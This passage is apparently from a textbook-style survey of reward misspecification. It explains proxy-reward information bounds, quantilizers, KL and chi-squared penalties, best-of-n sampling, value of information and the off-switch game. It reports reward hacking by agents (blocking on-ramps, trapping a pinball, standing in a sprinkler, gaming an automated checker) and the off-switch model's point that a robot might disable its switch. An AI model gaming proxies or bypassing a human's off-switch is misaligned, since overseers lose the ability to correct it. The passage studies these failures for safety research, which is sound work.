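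The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. But a person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times the largest dataset in the study by Aouad and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more information. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

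They have since reconsidered what should count as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an early version of this definition problematic, because it relies on assumptions about what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do. Their replacement compares the agent's value $V$ with two others. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

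$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

In Minecraft, for example, players may spend years building a city. The simple sequence might be a world of randomly arranged blocks, so the drop from the baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ to the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ represents losing the city. A robot that breaks a vase leaves things only slightly worse than the baseline. In a small grid world that Marklund and colleagues work out in full, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a value of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The new definition changes which results count as catastrophes, but the information bound still holds for the threshold it uses.

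### Whether outcomes are independent

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that the agent learns nothing about one outcome from how good another is. This is unrealistic, since two futures for the energy grid that differ by one line in a log file are almost certainly equally good.

Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer. They sort outcomes into known clusters, where outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The same bound then holds, but with the attainability of clusters instead of single outcomes. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the agent can attain either every outcome in a cluster or none of them, a cluster is no more attainable than a single outcome and the bound doesn't change.

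The bound can collapse without that extra assumption. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others in its cluster, and the agent can attain a cluster if it can attain any outcome in it:

| Outcomes in each cluster | Attainability of a cluster | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,330 bits |
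| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 bits |

The assumption of equal attainability is plausible for outcomes that differ only in trivial details. For example, if the agent can't prevent a storm, it can't prevent it whatever the log files contain. The assumption is less plausible for a broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which a capable agent could probably bring about in many unrelated ways. However, such a broad cluster is likely to contain outcomes that people would value very differently, which would violate the condition that every outcome in a cluster has the same reward.

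Rewards can also follow a pattern across all outcomes. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 50 known features, as in inverse reward design, a designer could specify it with 1,600 bits, at 32 bits per weight. The proxy would then be essentially exact, however many outcomes there were. Human preferences are probably more complicated than a weighted sum, but they are more regular than a separate random draw for every outcome. The number of bits a safe proxy needs depends on where they fall between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

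The theorem also covers only consequentialist rewards, which score outcomes, not rewards that score actions, such as a reward for imitating what a person would do. It assumes that the designer sets the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps asking people what they want. It is unclear how far the theorem applies to a trained model with fixed parameters, because such a model may not be explicitly maximising anything.

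### Why limited optimisation can still help

A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. At $\lambda=0$ the agent chooses at random from those policies and earns the contemporary value $V_0$. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent more often chooses the policies with the highest expected proxy reward.

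Under the theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits with which the agent earns more than $V_0$ at some strength $\lambda$. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in their actual value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to $\eta$ times the true reward plus independent normal noise, where $\eta$ is now a small positive number. Reducing $\eta$ makes the information in the proxy as small as the designer likes. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, each unit increase in it raises the agent's expected true reward by about

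$$\eta\times\text{(average variance of true value among the policies in }P_0)$$

This is positive, so a little optimisation always helps with this proxy. The noise doesn't affect the average at first, because it is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. If $P_0$ contains two policies, with true rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. With $\eta=0.01$, the expected true reward then rises at a rate of 0.0025 per unit of $\lambda$.

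The theorem guarantees only that some improvement exists, and the improvement may be tiny. It also assumes a well-chosen proxy whose errors are independent of the true reward. Optimising a proxy that systematically favours harmful policies could lower the true reward from the start, as in the budget example if the town had already been spending too little on flood defences. The theorem also does not give a way to find the best $\lambda$. For that, the designer has to measure the true reward at several values of $\lambda$, or at least have some evidence about how the proxy's errors change as the agent moves away from familiar behaviour.

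## Staying close to behaviour already trusted

A little optimisation of an imperfect proxy can help where a lot would do harm, so an agent needs to limit how much it optimises. It can start from a base policy and limit how much the proxy reward changes that policy. Actions that people rarely take, for which nobody has checked the proxy, then stay fairly rare.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple method of this kind in 2016. Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. With $q=1$ it imitates the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes to pick only the best-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

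Suppose planners choosing from the four-plan table have so far picked plan A 70% of the time, B 15%, D 14% and C 1%. The proxy R1 ranks the plans C, B, D, A, from best to worst. With $q=0.1$, the top tenth consists of C's 1 percentage point and 9 of B's 15, so the quantilizer picks C 10% of the time and B 90%.

| | Average if R1 (the proxy) is true | If R2 is true | If R3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
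| Base policy | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.3$ | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 7.3 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Plug-in rule | 10 | 4 | −20 |

With the probabilities in the original table, the quantilizer with $q=0.1$ averages 5.74. That is almost as good as plan B, which has the highest average at 5.8, even though the quantilizer didn't use those probabilities.

Taylor's guarantee concerns the hidden cost $c(a)$, the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of action $a$. Assume for now that this is never negative. If $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\pi_q$ the quantilizer, then no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

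$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\times\text{(the base policy's average hidden cost)}$$

If R3 is true, the hidden costs of plans A to D are 0, 6, 30 and 4. The base policy's average hidden cost is 0.15 × 6 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.14 × 4 = 1.76, so the bound for $q=0.1$ is 1.76 / 0.1 = 17.6. The quantilizer's actual average hidden cost is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4. This is below the bound because only plan C becomes ten times as likely as under the base policy. Plan B becomes six times as likely, and the quantilizer never picks plan D.

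Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose a rule makes some action $t$ times as likely as the base policy does, and the planner knows only that the base policy's average hidden cost is $k$. All of that cost might come from this action, which would make the rule's expected cost $tk$. To keep the cost within $k/q$ wherever it comes from, a rule therefore can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within that limit because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

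The plug-in rule makes plan C a hundred times as likely, so a base cost of 1.76 could rise to 176. If the base policy never chose C, its record would put no limit on the cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some mixtures of optimisation and imitation have the same weakness. An agent that gives each action a bonus for being common, but always takes the action with the highest total, can still choose one that people almost never take.

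### Choosing the fraction

A smaller $q$ raises the average proxy reward, but it also raises the upper bound on the hidden cost, $k/q$. The planner can choose the $q$ that maximizes the guaranteed true reward, which is the average proxy reward minus $k/q$.

If R2 is true, the base policy's average hidden cost is 0.36. The guaranteed true reward is 4.4 for $q=1$, 5.4 for $q=0.3$ and 3.7 for $q=0.1$, and 0.3 is the best choice. If $k$ is above 0.79, as it is under R3, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than plain imitation. The planner therefore needs to estimate the hidden cost of current practice. She could do this by auditing a sample of past decisions, which is usually much easier than predicting what an unfamiliar plan would do.

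### Hidden benefits

The proxy can also leave out something good. Suppose a clinic scores its nurses by patients seen per hour, and the slowest shifts are often the ones where a nurse stopped to talk and noticed a serious illness. A quantilizer that copies the fastest tenth of shifts would lose this benefit, and the guarantee above doesn't cover the loss because it holds only if the proxy never understates an action's value.

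Carey works out what happens without that assumption. Let the hidden reward be the true reward minus the proxy reward, and suppose that it averages at least $-k$ under the base policy. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be:

- **It is never above some limit $c$.** The quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but a weaker one. Its expected hidden loss is at most $k/q+c(1-q)/q$. With $k=1$, $c=2$ and $q=0.1$, that is 28 instead of 10, because hidden benefits of the base policy may have been masking larger hidden costs.
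- **It is never below $-c$, but can be arbitrarily good.** Either imitation, which loses at most $k$, or full optimisation, which loses at most $c$, has the best guarantee. A quantilizer may drop exactly those actions that have the hidden benefits, and every action it keeps could then lose the full $c$. An agent that accepts that risk might as well take the action with the highest proxy reward.
- **It has no limit in either direction.** Only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the base policy does and another less often. The first could be terrible and the second wonderful, with the two balancing out under the base policy.

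How often a quantilizer is the right choice therefore depends on how often people's ordinary behaviour has large benefits that nobody has written down. These benefits seem unlikely in a narrow task with a clear purpose, such as driving a delivery route, but quite likely in running a hospital or a government department.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using people's recorded play as the base policy. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the episodes with the highest proxy reward. He compared them with an agent that imitated all the episodes and with one that learned to maximise the proxy.

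| Task | Recorded episodes | True reward | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Finishing quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Hopping forwards without falling | Leaning forwards | Leant forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

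The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat imitation, but those with larger $q$ barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore true only if imitation isn't counted as a baseline.

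The theory predicted a different pattern. The quantilizer's guarantee holds in Video Pinball but not in Hopper, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden reward is never positive. One possible reason for the mismatch is the small amount of data. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these agents had to learn from examples, and the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games.

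### Choosing the base policy

MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, stresses that a quantilizer depends heavily on its base policy. The base policy could be the set of actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. Suppose an AI system is asked to lower the cancer rate. A plan that gives people some other fatal illness first might score highly on its proxy. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan if the base policy gives it a very low probability.

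The same reasoning addresses an objection to satisficing, the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a powerful maximiser and hand over the task, since the maximiser's results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it. But if engineers routinely hand such tasks to optimising software, the base policy will include that behaviour, and the quantilizer may often do the same.

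A base policy also has to include good actions often enough to be useful. If human researchers come up with a working cure once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about a millionth to usually find one. The guarantee then allows up to a million times the base policy's hidden harm, which is little protection. A quantilizer is better suited to doing a familiar job as well as people do on their best days.

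### Decisions with many steps

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Small changes at each step multiply. Suppose a worker does a job with ten steps and cuts a corner at each step half the time, saving a minute. The worker cuts all ten corners in one job out of 1,024. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q=0.5$ always takes the faster half of the options, so it cuts all ten corners every time. In general, a sequence of ten actions can become $(1/q)^{10}$ times as likely, which is 1,024 times for $q=0.5$.

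The agent can avoid this by ranking whole jobs instead of single steps. With $q=0.5$, no complete sequence then becomes more than twice as likely, and the agent cuts all ten corners at most once in 512 jobs. However, it must be able to predict or sample entire sequences before it acts.

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also picks a whole policy at random, choosing among those that lead to states with an observed reward above some threshold. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8, but five of them are corrupt and have a true reward of zero. An agent that spreads its time evenly over the 100 gets at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average, while a maximiser may go straight to a corrupt state and stay there. The guarantee is weaker where the agent can't remain in one state, because it then spends much of its time travelling between the good ones.

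### Penalties for moving away

A quantilizer sets a hard limit on how much likelier any action can become. Most AI developers use a penalty instead. When they train a language model with a reward model, they usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\hat R$ is the proxy reward, $D$ is the chosen divergence and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For a single choice, we can solve this exactly. With the KL divergence, the best policy is

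$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

With the chi-squared divergence, it is

$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\left(1+\frac{\hat R(a)-\bar R}{2\lambda}\right)$$

as long as no probability comes out negative. Here $\bar R$ is the base policy's average proxy reward. An action's probability therefore grows exponentially with its proxy reward under a KL penalty but only in a straight line under a chi-squared penalty.

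The difference matters most for rare actions with very high scores, such as plan C. In the four-plan example, we can set each method's strength so that all of them average 6.87 on the proxy:

| Method | Chance of choosing plan C | Average if R3 is true |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\lambda=1.39$ | 22.6% | −2.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=0.395$ | 7.6% | −0.2 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.22$ | 4.6% | 0.3 |

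### What a penalty protects against

A penalty can look like an arbitrary way to make an agent more cautious, but it often amounts to maximin over a particular reward set. Suppose the planner knows that the proxy's error $\delta(a)$ averages zero under the base policy, with a standard deviation of $e$. A new policy's average error is then

$$\sum_a\bigl(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\bigr)\,\delta(a)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(a)}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi_0(a)}\,\delta(a)\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\;e$$

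The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whose two sides are equal if the error is proportional to $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)-1$, so that the proxy most overstates the reward of the actions whose probability grew by the largest factor. The worst true reward that fits what the planner knows is therefore exactly the proxy reward minus $e\sqrt{\chi^2}$. An agent that maximises this penalised score follows maximin, and the correct penalty weight is $e$, the size of the error under the base policy.

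A KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ protects against a different set of reward errors, all those for which $e^{\delta(a)/\lambda}$ averages at most 1 under the base policy. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor studied such equivalences between penalties and reward sets in 2021. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine did the same for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random choice.

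The two sets allow different amounts of error on rare actions. If the base policy takes an action with probability $p$, the KL set allows the proxy to overstate the action's reward by at most $\lambda\ln(1/p)$, whereas the chi-squared set allows about $1/\sqrt p$ standard deviations. For a one-in-a-million action, these limits are $13.8\lambda$ and 1,000 standard deviations. A KL penalty therefore offers little protection if the proxy greatly overstates the reward of actions that people almost never take.

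Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with very small KL divergence from the base policy, but no more true reward than the base policy gets. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high true reward.

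For example, suppose the error follows the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. About one answer in $10^{18}$ from the base policy then has an error above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once every 10,000 times, and otherwise matches the base policy, raises the average proxy reward by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.003. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000. A chi-squared penalty would prevent this, because the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 95,000 in the Student-t example.

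An agent that only samples from its base policy would never come across an answer this rare. Training or a deliberate search might, so the result is more worrying for those methods. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

### Correlated proxies

The chi-squared argument requires the designer to know how large the proxy's errors are. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan instead start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. They require only that $r$ is positive. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

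Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Let $T$ be its gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward. Both standard deviations are for the base policy, and $\chi^2$ now compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The bound is

$$T\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof has three steps:

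1. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call the results $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward.
2. Consider the difference $\tilde Z-rZ$. Under the base policy its mean is zero and its variance is $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$.
3. Under the new policy, this difference averages $G-rT$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, that is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

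Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The designer can be sure of an improvement only while the divergence is below about 2.8.

A worse proxy gives a weaker best possible guarantee, even though the factor $1/r$ grows as the correlation falls. $G$ can't be larger than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so at a divergence of 1 the best possible guarantee is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

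The guarantee has gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound is not positive for any policy. An agent that maximised the bound in these problems would only match the base policy's reward. The bound is also uninformative for a policy that enters even one state the base policy never visits, because the divergence is then infinite. Finally, applying the guarantee requires estimating $r$ from measurements of the true reward, though only for ordinary behaviour.

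### Measuring distance by situations reached

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should compare their occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations those choices lead to. In their example, a controller gives insulin to people with diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy on any single dose, but the shortfall adds up until the patients' blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that practically no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. When a chatbot gives a single answer to a single prompt, its choice doesn't affect later situations, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

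Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to predict which of the two policies produced a given state and action. If they train it on equally many examples from each policy, the odds it gives estimate how much more common that state and action have become.

They tested the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy is known to produce bad results. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars raise it by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear but leaves other drivers stuck. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the insulin proxy gives the price of treatment more weight than health. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In the chatbot environment, the proxy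 is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
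| KL, choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | **16.94** | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as choices | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | **−1.15** | **−11.17** | **−47.6** | same as choices | **9.17** |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. Penalties on choices hardly helped with the pandemic or insulin. For insulin, occupancy penalties closed most of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Chi-squared's advantage over KL is smaller and less consistent. When the penalty compared only the states visited, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24 against −10.68.

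These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't see in practice. In the tomato world, the penalised agent beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last row isn't an upper limit.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by applying maximin directly. Their reward set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy. Any such function, once rescaled, equals

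$$Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$$

where $W$ is some quantity uncorrelated with the proxy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An imagined adversary can choose $W$. The new policy has moved a total distance of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the base policy, of which $G$ was in the direction of the proxy. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$ was in other directions, and the adversary makes $W$ fall as steeply as possible along them. The worst case is

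$$T\;\ge\;rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the sharper bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8 at a divergence of 1, while the older bound guarantees 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the bounds are −0.24 and −0.25. Both cross zero at $\chi^2=G^2/(1-r^2)$, so the sharper bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that the older one didn't, but it can change which policy looks best.

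Liu and colleagues trained agents on the same five kinds of problem. Their agents did better in the worst case than those trained with the older penalty and about as well on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case comparison favours the new method by design, since the method optimises the worst case.

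A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and commuting time. The assumption rules out far-fetched reward functions and shows which features the agent is most likely to exploit. But this version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from training, which is the problem a designer with an incomplete proxy is most likely to have.

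Liu and colleagues also found that the older method had undertrained the network that estimates how common each state has become. As a result, its agents still entered some states that the base policy never visits. Training that network for longer improved the older method too, so some of its apparent weakness came from poor estimates of distance.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A developer can also stay close to a base policy without further training by using best-of-$n$ sampling. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee limiting hidden harm as a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. In the four-plan example, it averages 7.1 on the proxy and −0.8 if R3 is true. But the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows, and best-of-1,000 could multiply the base policy's hidden harm by 1,000.

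One remedy is to select less strictly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that balance the proxy reward against staying close to the original model, including one that draws a random number of samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. The robot spreads its choice over several high-scoring actions rather than always taking the best of 75 candidates, so a single overestimate can't determine what it does.

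In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic rule that uses the chi-squared penalty to choose among samples. In its general form, the rule gives each answer a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and never picks answers below the threshold. The penalty's weight sets the threshold.

Suppose that out of 100 sampled answers, 90 score 0, nine score 2, and one scores 10 because of an error in the reward model. Best-of-100 always returns the faulty answer. With a weight of 0.25, the chi-squared rule sets the threshold at −0.22 and returns the faulty answer 20% of the time and one of the nine good answers 40% of the time. These percentages stay the same if the model writes 1,000 answers in the same proportions. The main advantage over best-of-$n$ is that extra samples make the result more precise without making the optimisation stronger.

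*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. A network learns to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so the size of its error is used as the penalty. In tests with a small Llama model and up to 512 samples, penalty weights of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 mostly did better than either the reward model or the penalty alone. The method was also more stable than chi-squared sampling, and combining the two was about as stable as the penalty alone. These results come from one small language model and one reward model, so they don't show which method is better in general.

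### When the error has a known range

If the proxy's errors can't be extreme, even a KL limit gives a guarantee. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers errors that all lie within an interval of width $M$. Moving from the base policy to a new policy changes the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

The average can change by at most $M$ times the share of probability that the policy has moved. By Pinsker's inequality, that share is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

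With a KL divergence of 0.02, the change is at most $0.1M$. At a divergence of 2, the bound is $M$, which the change can never exceed anyway. Best-of-4 has a divergence of about 0.6, so the extra error is at most $0.56M$. For best-of-1,000, the inequality gives no useful limit.

A small divergence limits the damage, but a larger one doesn't always do more harm. In an example from Wahi, three answers are equally likely and worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that moves most of the probability to the first answer has a divergence of 0.28 but lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that raises the second answer's probability to 0.4 has a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.4.

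Developers also have to choose the right measure of distance to limit. Many now improve a system by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining the model, and they may cap the number of edits. This doesn't cap the change in behaviour, because one added line can alter every answer. Wahi describes a commercial system in which a single change to the instructions raised the pass rate on one automated check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had learned to use vocabulary that the checker rewarded, but had become no more precise at finding defects.

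Staying close to the base policy can't correct an error that the base policy already makes often. In another of Wahi's examples, the base policy gives a worthless answer half the time, and the proxy scores that answer 0.9 out of 1. Even a method that allows only a narrow range of changes lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, because it gives the common answer more often. Under the base policy, the correlation between this proxy and the true reward is about −0.43, so a designer who checked it would have known not to optimise the proxy.

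## Keeping options open, asking and deferring

To correct the errors that a base policy already makes, a planner needs better information about the true reward, and she needs it while she can still change her choice. Suppose an adviser can tell the planner in the four-plan example which reward function is true. She would then choose plan C under R1, plan D under R2 and plan A under R3, for an average of

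$$0.6\times 10+0.3\times 6+0.1\times 4=8.2$$

Without the answer, her best option is plan B, which averages 5.8 points. The answer is therefore worth up to 2.4 points. Decision analysts call this difference the value of information.

By her own probabilities, free information can't lower her average, because she could ignore the answer and choose plan B anyway. It raises the average only if at least one possible answer would change her choice.

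A planner who can ask questions has to keep the candidate reward functions separate. She could safely replace them with their mean if she had nothing left to learn, but doing so here would make plan B worth 5.8 and every question look worthless.

### Which question to ask, and when to stop

The table compares three questions for an adviser who will only answer yes or no. The last column is for a planner who has no probabilities and picks by minimax regret once she has the answer.

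| Question | Information in the answer | Average after asking | Value of the answer | Largest regret that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is R1 true? | 0.97 bits | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Is R2 true? | 0.88 bits | 6.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Is R3 true? | 0.47 bits | 7.6 | 1.8 | 2 |

Asking about R2 resolves nearly twice as much uncertainty as asking about R3, but the answer is worth only a sixth as much. If the answer is no, the planner still picks plan B. If it is yes, she switches to plan D and gains 1 point.

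This matters for active reward learning, in which a program chooses which questions to ask about the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, for example, asks the designer to compare reward functions and picks the comparisons expected to be most informative. Such a program may ask about distinctions that don't affect the decision. But information about the reward function can also be useful in later decisions, and a program can often estimate how much information a question will provide without solving a new planning problem for every possible answer.

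A planner without probabilities starts with a largest regret of 3, from plan B. Asking about R1 or R3 will certainly reduce it to 2 or less, while asking about R2 might not reduce it. In a problem with thousands of unknown rewards, testing every question this way takes too long. A faster method is to multiply the width of each reward's possible range by how often the agent would encounter that reward, then ask about the reward with the largest product. A reward with a range of 10 that affects one step in a hundred scores 0.1, while one with a range of 2 that affects every other step scores 1, so the agent asks about the second.

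The planner should stop asking when no remaining question would gain her more points than it deducts. Suppose each question deducts 1 point. She asks whether R1 is true, and if the answer is yes, she chooses plan C. If it is no, R2 has a probability of 75% and R3 of 25%, so plan D averages 5 points. Knowing which of the two is true would raise that average to 5.5, a gain of only 0.5 points, so she should stop asking. A planner who uses minimax regret can stop when her largest regret is less than the number of points the next question would deduct.

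Errors in the answers reduce the value of asking. If the adviser's answer about R1 is right 80% of the time, it is worth about 1.2 points instead of 2.2. Judging questions one at a time can also make the planner stop asking too early. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if two of a client's tastes match and −20 if they differ, and doing nothing is worth 0. If each taste is equally likely to go either way, learning one of them leaves the odds of a match even, so neither answer is worth anything alone, but learning both is worth 5.

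### The off-switch game

An agent can also ask about a single action it already has in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure of the true reward $U$ of some action. It has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

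If the human knows $U$ and always decides correctly, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting therefore yields the average of $\max(U,0)$, which is at least as much as the robot could get by acting or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't hurt, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive.

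Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu=0.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma=1$. Acting at once yields 0.50 on average. Waiting yields

$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)=0.5\times 0.691+0.352=0.70$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and $\varphi$ is its density. The human vetoes the action about 31% of the time, and the possibility of a veto is worth 0.20.

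The gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, the veto is worth 0.57, but with a standard deviation of 0.25 it is worth only 0.002. The gain also depends on how well the human's decision reflects the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield less than the 0.50 expected from acting, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

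Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. A robot with another way to learn about $U$ might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

### Overseers who make mistakes

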